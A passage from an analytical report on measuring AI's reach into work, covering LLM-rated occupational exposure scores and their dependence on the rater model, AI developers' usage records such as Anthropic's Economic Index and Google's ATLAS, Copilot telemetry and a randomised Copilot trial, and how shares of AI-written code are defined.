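Moving from no credit to full credit adds 69 million exposed workers in the 2023 ratings and 35 million in the new ones. The new index finds more or fewer exposed workers than the old one, depending on the row. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which row is correct, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That seems right for a retraining budget, where a planner may want to act before the software exists. But for someone asking what AI could do in offices this year, a list of the features software makers have shipped would replace much of the half credit with either full credit or none.

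### Why the choice of rater matters

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to three newer models. Agreement between the models fell as low as 57%, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, give the range of averages as 0.14 to 0.51. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* instead presents 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with "high direct exposure", which is a different quantity. The choice of model also changed the estimated employment effect in counties with more exposed jobs. The effect was negative and significant with one model's ratings, and positive and insignificant with another's.

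The original ratings had a milder version of this problem. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks when asked whether a model alone was enough. Each put only about 15% of tasks in that class, and two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the same rating to only about a third of the tasks that humans considered exposed to a model alone.

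Exposure rankings vary much less between raters than exposure levels do. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025, since revised to include 2026 models), Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in 25 British occupation groups. They combined the ratings with survey answers about how important each activity is in a person's job. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the rater. But the correlations between pairs of raters' rankings were 0.74 to 0.92.

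Changing the time threshold has a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues normally count a task as exposed if AI would save a quarter of the time it takes. When they raised the threshold to half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the order of the jobs barely changed. They also tested the half credit for software-dependent tasks by checking how strongly each kind of exposure predicts whether workers say they use AI. For their main rater, workers' answers implied a weight of about a third, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a half is still plausible. The choice of weight made almost no difference to how well the index predicted AI use.

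Exposure studies rank occupations more reliably than they estimate the share of jobs exposed. A finding that office administrators are more exposed than roofers is fairly reliable, but an estimate that 38% of jobs are highly exposed mostly reflects the choice of model and cut-off. Growth estimates that use exposure shares depend on these less reliable shares.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) finds that disagreement between models' ratings is concentrated in administrative and clerical tasks, and that the competing ratings are mostly defensible readings of the same rubric. People do these tasks in email, spreadsheets and record systems, so the ratings are least settled for some of the work where software makers are adding the most AI.

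Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores are more stable but measure something else, namely whether a developer could build a practice environment in which AI learns the task by trial and error, as Microsoft did with its practice version of Excel. The occupation scores from their main rating model correlate at about 0.97 with those from two other models. Some of that agreement is easy to reach, because 44% of tasks score zero for needing a human body and the models rarely differ on which ones. Power plant operators rank high on this index and musicians low, the reverse of their places in the 2023 scores. The index may be more useful for judging where AI is heading, but less useful for judging which features a firm could switch on today.

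### Checking the ratings against use

If exposure ratings are valid, AI use should be more common in occupations with high scores. The usual check is to compare the ratings with observed exposure, a measure Anthropic's researchers build from records of conversations with their model Claude. Across 756 occupations, the four versions of the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* have correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with observed exposure, so each accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in it.

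That is a respectable result, but it barely improves on the old scores, despite three years of new evidence and better methods. GPT-4's ratings from 2023 have a correlation of 0.64, and the only version that clearly beats them is one that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit Claude usage.

The check is also partly circular. Observed exposure sets a task to zero if the 2023 ratings put it in the no-exposure class, however often people use Claude for it. The check therefore can't detect tasks that people use AI for but the 2023 ratings classed as unexposed. A fairer test looks only at tasks that the 2023 ratings classed as exposed, and compares one with recorded Claude use to one without. The 2023 score ranks the used task higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, and the re-estimates do so 64% to 67% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The re-estimates seem better at identifying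 which of these tasks people use AI for, which the headline correlation doesn't show.

Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, so an index can correlate better with Claude usage if it gives higher scores to the jobs Claude's users hold.

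Workers' own reports provide a check that doesn't depend on one company. Given a British worker who says they use AI and one who says they don't, the index from Henseke and colleagues ranks the user higher 72% of the time. But workers may not recognise all the AI they use, which is a problem for every survey of embedded AI. Henseke and colleagues point out that people may recognise problem-solving software as AI but not grammar correction. If public discussion has also led the raters to overrate well-known uses, their ratings will agree with workers' reports partly because both reflect that discussion.

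### Are the ratings worth having?

The raters are largely guessing, as critics say. The human raters in 2023 reviewed model outputs for OpenAI and were not nurses or electricians. They mostly rated activities without knowing which occupations involved them. Using many models as raters reduces only some errors. Averaging nine raters increased the reliability of the British ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all nine share.

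Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (2026) that both Felten's index and the 2023 ratings largely measure how much thinking a job involves. If so, a finding that "exposed" jobs changed after 2022 may reflect changes in office work in general. Agreement between the two measures is weak evidence against this because both draw on O\*NET, as Yu points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026).

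A second weakness is that the task lists are static. Updating O\*NET accounts for tasks that appear or disappear, but not for work that no list captures, such as using judgment or knowing whom to ask. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs can't really be broken down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

Even an updated measure can miss embedded AI, because many features save a little time on a lot of tasks. Suppose autocomplete and automatic summaries cut 10% from each of 20 equally long tasks. The total saving is the same as halving four of them, but every task stays below the threshold, so the occupation scores zero. There are signs of this in the version of the new index adjusted to Claude usage, where 24% of the tasks with recorded use are rated as having no exposure. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation but are slow for another reason.

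The third objection, that feasibility isn't use, is correct. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's data have any observed exposure, compared with 55% rated as exposed in some way in 2023. But the difference between feasibility and use is also the best argument for having ratings. A zero in Claude's records may mean that AI can't do the task, that nobody has tried, or that people use a different product. Lawyers who use a specialised legal service, for example, look like non-users in those records. Only ratings, among these instruments, cover all such tasks, including those that AI could already help with but no one has yet used it for.

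Direct tests of AI on real work can also cover capabilities that people aren't using. Lund and colleagues discuss the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents produce acceptable results on projects from actual remote jobs. Such a test measures performance instead of relying on a rater's guess, but it covers only the projects it samples, while a rating exercise can cover nearly 19,000 tasks in one run.

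The defence works for rankings but much less well for percentages. A statistical agency deciding which workers to ask first about AI features in their software could reasonably start with the occupations at the top of an exposure ranking. It would also need to ask some workers near the bottom, because an occupation in which AI saves a little time on many tasks could be ranked too low.

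## What do AI developers' usage records show, and whom do they miss?

AI developers' usage records show which tasks people use a particular AI product for, but not how much of the workforce uses AI for those tasks. The records contain the requests themselves, so they don't depend on raters' guesses or workers' memories. But each company's records cover only its own users, and they show the least about people who reach a model through another company's software.

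The main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on the use of Claude that Anthropic began publishing in 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have released similar studies.

### How private conversations become statistics

People tell chatbots about their health, their clients and their colleagues, so a developer can't simply hand the conversations to economists. Instead, Anthropic has Claude read a sample of anonymised conversations and answer the same questions about each one. For the January 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) asked how complex the task was, whether it was for work, study or personal use, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded.

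Another step matches conversations to O\*NET's list of work tasks. According to Yin and Ogut, Anthropic's tool Clio turns each conversation and task description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then assigns each conversation to the task whose numbers are closest. Anthropic publishes only aggregate figures, such as the share of conversations that fall under each task.

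Google has described its privacy steps in more detail. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Filters first remove contact details, financial records and health information, and random codes replace the identifiers in the logs. Google's model Gemini summarises each interaction, and the system discards the full text. It then groups similar summaries, has a model write a label for each group, and matches the label to an occupation and a task. It drops any group with fewer than ten users.

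Suppose the clerk at the furniture wholesaler had pasted her 200 complaints into Google's Gemini app. Her request might remain in the records as part of a group labelled "sorting customer complaints and proposing refunds", matched to customer service. The steps that protect her privacy would remove her job title, her employer and her decision about each refund, along with most of what a researcher would need to work out who is using AI.

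Google tested the matching on invented conversations whose correct category it already knew, and compared the model's labels with people's. Iscenko and colleagues report that their classifiers did at least as well as human experts in these tests. The researchers trust the results more for broad occupational groups than for individual jobs.

### The June 2026 edition

By mid-2026 much of Claude's work consisted of long tasks done with little supervision, and Anthropic judged that chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with one that includes some conversations from every day, which makes short-lived changes visible. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

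Anthropic also began to classify what each conversation produced. Its classifier found an output in 93% of conversations in the chat and Cowork products, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). Output labels supplement task labels, which describe the subject of a request, by giving some idea of what the user got from the conversation. They don't show whether the user used the output.

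The third addition was a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records for about 9,700 people, with up to 20 sessions each. It revealed a serious problem with inferring people's jobs from their conversations. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. If so, most of their sessions are counted under other occupations.

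The respondents aren't typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, only 12% were women, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. The survey is therefore better for checking what the usage labels mean than for estimating how common AI use is.

In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June 2026 as its latest update. The company has since published narrower studies, including one of 207,049 sessions by researchers, which is described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

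### Why chat products give such different pictures

The developers count different things. OpenAI classifies single messages, using the ten before each one as context, according to Bick and colleagues. Anthropic's first study classified each conversation under a single task. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft allowed a conversation to count under several work activities. They used roughly 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, which is Microsoft's public chatbot, not the Copilot assistant inside Excel.

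Bick and colleagues compared the three companies' results across 332 work activities. The correlation was 0.38 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares, 0.26 between OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and 0.08 between Anthropic's and Microsoft's. All three also differed from what workers reported in the Real-Time Population Survey, with correlations of 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft.

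Some disagreement would remain even if every label were correct, because the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

Chats about a task = the task's share of all work × the share of that work done with AI × chats needed each time

Suppose editing makes up 10% of work and programming makes up 2%. Suppose also that people use AI for a fifth of the editing, with one message per job, and for half of the programming, with ten messages per job.

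Editing: 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.02

Programming: 0.02 × 0.50 × 10 = 0.10

AI helps with twice as much editing as programming, but programming produces five times as many messages. An AI developer's usage figures combine all three factors, which can't be separated without outside data.

The labels are also often wrong by O\*NET's standard, because the classifier usually has no information about the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data, O\*NET would count this as research in her field. A classifier given only the chat may instead assign a general data-analysis task that isn't on the list for economics professors. In OpenAI's records, 15.1% of use is classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations whose O\*NET lists include that activity. Many more people edit, but O\*NET includes their editing in larger tasks such as preparing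 reports.

A few of these catch-all labels account for most of the disagreement. A single activity makes up half to two-thirds of the squared difference between the survey and each company's figures. When Bick and colleagues compared the ranking of activities instead of their exact shares, the correlations between the three companies rose to 0.62–0.69. The companies' figures roughly agree on which activities are common, but agree much less on each activity's share.

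To fill in the missing job titles, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) linked work messages from some American users to the occupations they had reported. It classified 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as emails and scheduling, and only 21.8% as belonging to the user's own occupation. The remaining 17% or so involved tasks from other occupations, so a chat about a contract may well come from a landlord, or one about a website from a florist.

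### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used Claude's records to build observed exposure, which measures how much of a job's work already appears in AI use. Anthropic, which published the study, gives the steps:

1. Take the tasks that the 2023 exposure ratings consider feasible for a language model, with or without added software.
2. Count a task as covered if Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it.
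3. Give the task full weight if Claude does it automatically, and half weight if a person works through it with Claude.
4. Average across the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

For example, a bookkeeper might spend 40% of her time entering transactions, which Claude's users have fully automated, and 20% drafting reports, which they do together with Claude. She might spend another 30% reconciling accounts, which a language model could do but which is rare in the records, and the last 10% visiting clients, which a language model can't do.

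(0.40 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.10 × 0) = 0.50

Observed exposure is 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers. Across all computing and mathematical occupations it is 33%, although the 2023 ratings put 94% of their tasks within a language model's reach. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

Claude's records don't include work done with other products, so the gap between 94% and 33% isn't all unused capability. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude authorising drug refills, although they consider it feasible. A pharmacy's software could already be doing this with another company's model.

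### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut measure how far a product's records differ from the workforce by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

Representation ratio = share of conversations / share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation is as common in the records as in the workforce. In February 2026, the ratios on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, were far from 1 for both computing and food preparation:

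Computing: 32.3 / 3.4 ≈ 9.5

Food preparation: 0.7 / 8.8 ≈ 0.08

The table adds the API, Anthropic's business channel. The ratios follow from the shares that Yin and Ogut publish.

| Occupation group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai use | Ratio | Share of API use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
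| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The ratio measures the tasks people bring to the product, though Yin and Ogut treat it mainly as a measure of who uses it. It works as a measure of users' jobs only if they mostly bring tasks from their own occupation. Management's ratio of 0.6 suggests that managers are underrepresented on Claude.ai, yet they made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, about three times their share of employment. Managers may have been more willing to answer the survey, but the ratio would be low anyway if they mostly ask Claude to write code and emails.

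### How much the choice of records changes the results

Occupations' scores from these records change over time, although researchers often treat them as fixed. Yin and Ogut found that 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between Anthropic's releases for December 2024 and February 2026. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, treated the scores as fixed when they used the Anthropic index to divide occupations into high and low exposure and concluded that real wage growth had fallen in the exposed group.

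To find out whether this matters, they repeated one standard analysis, changing only the source of the exposure scores. The analysis uses 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024 to test whether employment fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones.

The estimated effect of AI exposure on employment can depend as much on which release of usage data a researcher chooses as on which company's data they use. The largest estimate was nearly twice the smallest, and both used data from Claude.ai. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the December 2024 data and 0.22 points with the February 2026 data. The estimate using Microsoft's data was 0.19 points.

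Yin and Ogut also report that the relationship between observed exposure and employment changes sign depending on which Anthropic channel supplies the data. Higher exposure went with lower employment when they rebuilt the measure from conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer channel. It went with higher employment when they used the API, the business channel, in all three releases they could compare. However, none of the API estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and both channels gave negative estimates when Yin and Ogut used each channel's raw conversation shares without the exposure formula.

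They then tried to correct for the mix of occupations by dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio. An occupation with a score of 0.75 and a ratio of 9.5 would drop to about 0.08. The correction shrank the employment effect by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Microsoft's measure. The link Massenkoff and McCrory had found between exposure and official forecasts of job growth shrank by 45%. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking.

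The 93% may well be too high, because dividing by the ratio assumes that a score rises in proportion to the number of conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory describe observed exposure as counting a task once its use passes a threshold, so ten times as many programmers on Claude wouldn't give programmers ten times the score. The correction still shows that the results are fragile, but it probably doesn't show that the mix of users explains nearly all of the estimated effect.

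### What reweighting can't repair

Reweighting accountants to match their share of the workforce doesn't make the ones who use Claude typical of the profession. They may bring it the tasks where AI helps most, while other accountants spend their time on different tasks. Correcting for this would require a representative survey of how workers divide their time among the tasks on the developer's list, and Yin and Ogut know of no such data. They suggest that the true effect lies between the original and reweighted estimates if the selection of tasks biases the results in the same direction as the selection of occupations. Nobody can check that assumption with the data developers currently publish.

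Usage records contain no data on people who don't use the product, and weighting the records can't correct for this. Bick and colleagues find that differences between tasks explain only about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for a given task. Much of the rest comes from differences between workers who use AI for many tasks and others with similar work who don't use it, and so don't appear in chat records.

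Further automation can also remove work from the records. If a firm replaces a clerk who used Claude with a system that runs on another model, her conversations stop and the occupation looks less exposed to AI. Usage records also don't show how much of a worker's time AI took over, whether it saved time, or whether the employer then wanted fewer workers.

Collecting more conversations doesn't solve any of these problems. A sample of 15 million describes a product's users very precisely, but it represents non-users no better than a smaller sample would.

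### Why embedded AI is the weak spot

Google's study, by Iscenko and colleagues, leaves out several widely used products that contain AI. It covers the Gemini app, which has over 900 million monthly users, and AI Mode, a chat-like version of Google search with over a billion. It excludes Google Workspace (which includes Gmail, Docs and Sheets), Google Translate and the AI Overviews that appear in search results. By Google's count, Workspace has over 3 billion users, Translate 1 billion and AI Overviews 2.5 billion. Many Workspace users may never use an AI feature, but the omitted products are where people are most likely to encounter AI without seeking it out.

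Features that other companies build on Gemini are mostly missing too. Google's researchers had the number of paid API requests from each country but not their content, so they couldn't match them to tasks. In one of their main conclusions, they report that under 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work are attempts to automate a task from start to finish, and that they find no evidence of imminent mass automation of office jobs. But companies that automate office work with Gemini would probably do so through the paid API or Google's business products, so the finding is poor evidence about automation, though it is good evidence about how people chat with AI.

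Anthropic classifies the content of API traffic, but only traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". This excludes requests from the customers of a software maker that buys access to Claude from a cloud reseller. If a customer's contract prevents the developer from keeping prompts, the developer has no text left to classify. Bick and colleagues note that the early OpenAI and Anthropic studies also excluded accounts provided by employers, although both companies have since released some data on business use.

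Traffic that does reach the sample is hard to interpret. A classifier could correctly label the sorting of 200 complaints as customer service work, but it would have little basis for telling whether the request came from a clerk, a software engineer testing the feature, or a program that runs automatically every night. Counting is also a problem, because one program might send all 200 complaints in a single call while another makes a separate call for each.

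Privacy rules can make this worse. Suppose a developer drops any group of requests that comes from fewer than ten users, as Google does, and counts each API account as one user. If a million people used a feature through one software company, and no other company offered anything like it, the developer would count one user and drop the feature's requests.

API records still contain some evidence about embedded AI. Office and administrative tasks have nearly twice the share of Anthropic's API traffic that they have on Claude.ai, and Massenkoff and McCrory report that the main tasks of customer service representatives appear increasingly often in the API traffic. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropic Economic Index report* that API customers automate more specialised tasks. A rise in such traffic suggests that companies are building AI into their systems for that kind of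 work, but it doesn't measure how many people the systems reach.

### What the records are good for

Developers have a good case for publishing these data. The Real-Time Population Survey runs only four times a year and has too few respondents for reliable figures on most occupations. Usage records cover millions of requests and can show a change within hours. They also include uses that a rater might not think of. For example, Iscenko and colleagues found car technicians and industrial mechanics sending Gemini pictures for help debugging wiring and checking machinery for wear.

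Developers who release their totals also let outsiders find faults. Yin and Ogut could write their critique because Anthropic publishes its task and occupation figures with each edition. But outsiders can't see the conversations, so they have to trust the developer's labels.

The records are most convincing when a different kind of source supports them. Google's researchers found that in the median occupation with any AI use, people used AI for 21% of the tasks. Bick and colleagues, who surveyed workers directly, found that in four out of five occupations more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had a rate of AI use above 70%. The two studies measure depth differently. A handful of enthusiastic users might make a task look widely adopted in chat records, but one such user can't do so in the survey. Still, both sources suggest that AI use is broad and shallow, and it's hard to think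 of one error that would produce this result in both.

Developers' records can support claims about what people do with a product, and about how that use changes while the product and the counting method stay the same. In Anthropic's June figures, when people produce a blog post or article with Claude, the median conversation in the chat and Cowork products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, has a single human prompt. If users moved from one product to the other, it would look like a change in how people work with AI, even if nobody used either product differently.

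## What do the usage counts inside workplace software record?

Usage counts inside workplace software record the actions that the software's maker counts as AI use. They can show which AI feature ran, in which program and department, and how many people with access never used it. But an automatic feature appears in the data only if the maker's rules include it, and a change in those rules can look like a change in how people work.

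### What host software can log

The developer whose model sorts the furniture wholesaler's 200 complaints receives little more than some text from a Microsoft service. Microsoft can also record that the request came from a workbook, which Excel feature handled it and which department the clerk works in. Its Copilot Dashboard shows employers some of this information, with separate counts for creating formulas, formatting tables and analysing data in Excel.

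Host software can also log whether the user kept a suggestion, as Microsoft does for code, but the employer may not see this. According to Microsoft's guide to the dashboard as of March 2025, the number of actions per user for each feature covers only the initial request, so it is the same whether the user inserts a drafted email or deletes it. A separate count of emails sent with Copilot's help comes closer to measuring acceptance, but it doesn't show how much of the draft the sender kept.

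Employers can count non-users because they have a list of every employee with access to a tool. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, points out that people who never try a tool leave no rows in its log, so an analyst has to compare the log with that list. There is no such list for the conversation statistics that AI developers publish.

### Who counts as an active Copilot user

In its usage report for employers, Microsoft counts people as active if they perform "an intentional action for an AI-powered capability". Clicking the Copilot icon in Word to open the chat pane doesn't count, but submitting a prompt does. Nobody requests automatic features, so for these Microsoft counts people who look at the result, for example by opening the AI notes in a meeting's Recap tab.

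Suppose nine employees with Copilot licences attend a recorded Teams meeting, and Copilot automatically writes notes. Three people open the notes in Teams, four read a copy that a colleague pasted into an email, and two ignore them. Seven people have read the notes, but the meeting adds at most three people to the count of active users. The dashboard's count of meetings summarised by Copilot leaves this meeting out, because Microsoft includes only meetings where someone sent Copilot a prompt.

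Other embedded AI doesn't appear in the counts. Microsoft's list of Outlook features includes email summaries, drafts, coaching on tone and several kinds of chat, but not autocomplete. The report covers only people with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so it also leaves out staff who have just the basic version of the assistant.

Microsoft has widened its definition of an active Copilot user several times. In August 2024 it added two kinds of chat inside Outlook, and on 1 July 2025 it added the web version of Copilot Chat in Outlook and Teams. Since 11 December 2025 it has also counted people who view certain AI-generated meeting documents in Loop, its program for shared pages. Suppose a firm had 400 active users in June 2025, and another 60 employees used Copilot only through the web chat in Teams. In July the count would have risen 15%, to 460, even if everyone worked as before.

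An employer could try to avoid this by building its own count from the audit log. Microsoft designed the log for security and legal compliance, so it warns that such counts may not match its usage report. Two analysts at the same firm could therefore report different numbers of active users for the same month without either making a mistake.

### Many users, little use

Counts of active users include both someone who asks Copilot for one summary a month and someone who uses it all day. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, has published two widely quoted findings on how deeply people use AI. *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026) covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. In 2025, 80% of them used AI, but 57% of those users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

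The other finding comes from ActivTrak, which followed 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations from late 2025 to mid-2026. Altemus (2026), in *Productivity Lab Findings*, reports that 2,369 of them had reached "workflow integration", the highest of three stages of use. That is 2% of all the workers and 4.6% of those who used AI. According to ActivTrak (2026), AI is consistently embedded in workflows at this stage. "Embedded" here describes people's habits, not features inside host software.

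ActivTrak describes people at this stage as setting the goal and approving the results while AI does the steps in between. But it assigns the stage by how often people use AI applications and whether they spend more than 10% of their time in them. A worker who chats with an AI tool for an hour a day could therefore qualify without delegating anything, while someone who gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it to work for an hour might not qualify.

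The time measure also seems to miss much of the AI in office programs. ActivTrak counts time spent directly inside an AI application and tells customers to look for it in their records of website and application use, so a clerk who uses Copilot in Excel may appear to be using only Excel. According to Altemus, employees used ChatGPT 27 times as much as the next most-used AI assistant, the code editor Cursor. This supports the suspicion that Copilot is undercounted, because it would be surprising if office workers used Cursor more than Copilot.

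The first study also found that 80% of people used AI, while the second found about 43%. A chart that joined the two figures would show AI use nearly halving within months. ActivTrak warns readers not to compare the newer figures with its other publications because the definitions differ.

ActivTrak has a commercial interest in finding that AI use is wide but shallow, since it sells employers tools to measure how deeply workers use AI. Altemus's article on the 57% ends by advertising a forthcoming dashboard for AI adoption. The general pattern is still believable, because surveys of workers also find that far more people use AI occasionally than daily.

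ActivTrak's advice on how much AI people should use has weaker support. Its chief executive argues that the best level for most employees may be in the middle (Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*). The middle stage has the highest rate of "healthy utilization", at 75%, but that measures whether people's productive hours fall within a target range, not what they produced.

### Stages of adoption

Young proposes stages based on what people do with an AI tool over time, with thresholds that an employer can calculate from its logs:

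- Notice: the person has access but hasn't used the tool.
- Attempt: the person has used it at least once.
- Navigate: the person has used it in at least three different weeks.
- Transform: the person has used it in at least six weeks, at least 60% of their sessions have 12 or more turns, and at least 55% of their tasks succeed.
- Embed: the person meets the conditions for Transform and has used it in at least 90% of the weeks since they started.

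Young also describes Microsoft's five tiers of users, which are based only on how often people use Copilot. "Habitual" users used it in at least nine of the last twelve weeks, and "power" users also average at least 15 actions a week. Young's stages add session length and whether tasks succeed, so they can be used to distinguish a department that often uses AI for small requests from one that uses it for longer work.

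Nobody has shown that the thresholds mark real changes in how people work. Young tested them on six simulated groups of 167 users each, one healthy and five with a particular problem, and the program identified all six correctly. But Young developed the simulated problems and the thresholds together, and says the test can't show that the thresholds are valid for real workers.

The stages also suit chatbots better than embedded AI. A clerk who has Excel sort 200 complaints with a single request every morning would never reach Transform, because her sessions are too short. Young acknowledges a similar problem with AI that runs on a schedule. As a firm hands it more work, staff make fewer requests, and the log looks the same as if they had stopped using the tool.

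### What happened when workers were given Copilot at random

Usage counts can't show what AI changed, because people who choose to use it may already work differently from those who don't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoided this problem. Half of the 7,137 workers, at 66 large firms, received a Copilot licence, and the researchers followed both groups for up to 24 weeks between September 2023 and October 2024. They used telemetry from Outlook, Teams and Word, and saw none of the content. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

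More than 90% of the workers assigned a licence used Copilot at least once, but in the last two months only about 37% used it in a given week. An employer could truthfully have reported either figure as its share of active users. Use ranged from 6% of weeks at the lowest firm to 75% at the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did.

The table shows the main effects. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

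| Outcome | Average before | Effect of a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours from start to finish of a one-person document | 158 | +0.6 (not significant) | +1.1 (not significant) |

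The document figures measure elapsed time, including nights and weekends, so they don't mean that anyone saved 73 hours of work. The number of documents people completed didn't change significantly, though a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), says workers with access created modestly more Word documents.

The researchers assigned licences at random, but workers decided for themselves whether to use Copilot regularly. To estimate the effect of regular use, Dillon and colleagues in essence divided the effect of a licence by the increase in regular users that licences caused, which the published results put at about 36 percentage points:

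−1.29 / 0.36 ≈ −3.6 hours a week

The 3.6-hour figure attributes the whole effect to regular users, so it is too high if people who used Copilot less often also saved some time. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

Some of the fall in email time may also come from how the telemetry measures it. Timing starts when someone opens an email in Outlook, and workers with licences opened about seven fewer emails a week. If they read summaries of those emails in Copilot's separate chat instead, the telemetry would not have counted that time. They still replied to about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have neglected their email.

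ActivTrak's data appear to show the opposite effect. Altemus reports that email activity rose by 104% among 10,584 employees in the 180 days after they adopted AI. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, and people may turn to AI when their workload grows. The randomised trial is much better evidence about Copilot in its first year, although AI tools have improved a lot since.

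Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in Outlook or Word, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can on their own change how they handle email, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. For the median worker, only 12% of close coworkers had a Copilot licence.

Microsoft's dashboard gives employers an estimate called "Copilot assisted hours". If someone asks Copilot to summarise an hour-long meeting after it ends, the estimate rises by a full hour. Each email draft adds six minutes, a figure from a study in which 147 people drafted a blog post. A firm whose staff generated 1,000 email drafts would see 100 assisted hours, worth $7,200 at the default rate of $72 an hour, even if they deleted every draft. Microsoft calls the figures broad approximations.

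### What "AI-written code" means

Technology companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai called this code "AI-generated and approved by engineers", a phrase repeated in the headline of Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Readers can tell from this phrase that a person approved the code, but not whether the 75% is a share of characters, lines or whole changes.

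Anthropic's latest figure is higher, with Claude writing over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the prospectus for its share sale. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't state how much of the code went into use without human editing.

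The unit can matter more than the amount of AI involved. Suppose a team adds four changes to its program in a day. An AI agent writes one of them, which is 900 lines long. Engineers write the other three, which total 100 lines, and accept autocomplete suggestions for half of the characters. If all lines are equally long and a line counts as AI-written only when AI wrote all of it, the AI share could be:

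By changes: 1 / 4 = 25%

By lines: 900 / 1,000 = 90%

By accepted characters: (900 + 50) / 1,000 = 95%

Google's 75% and Anthropic's 90% therefore can't show which company relies more on AI. Anthropic's own figures are also hard to compare. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, put Claude's share of the lines merged into production code at more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. Some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people.

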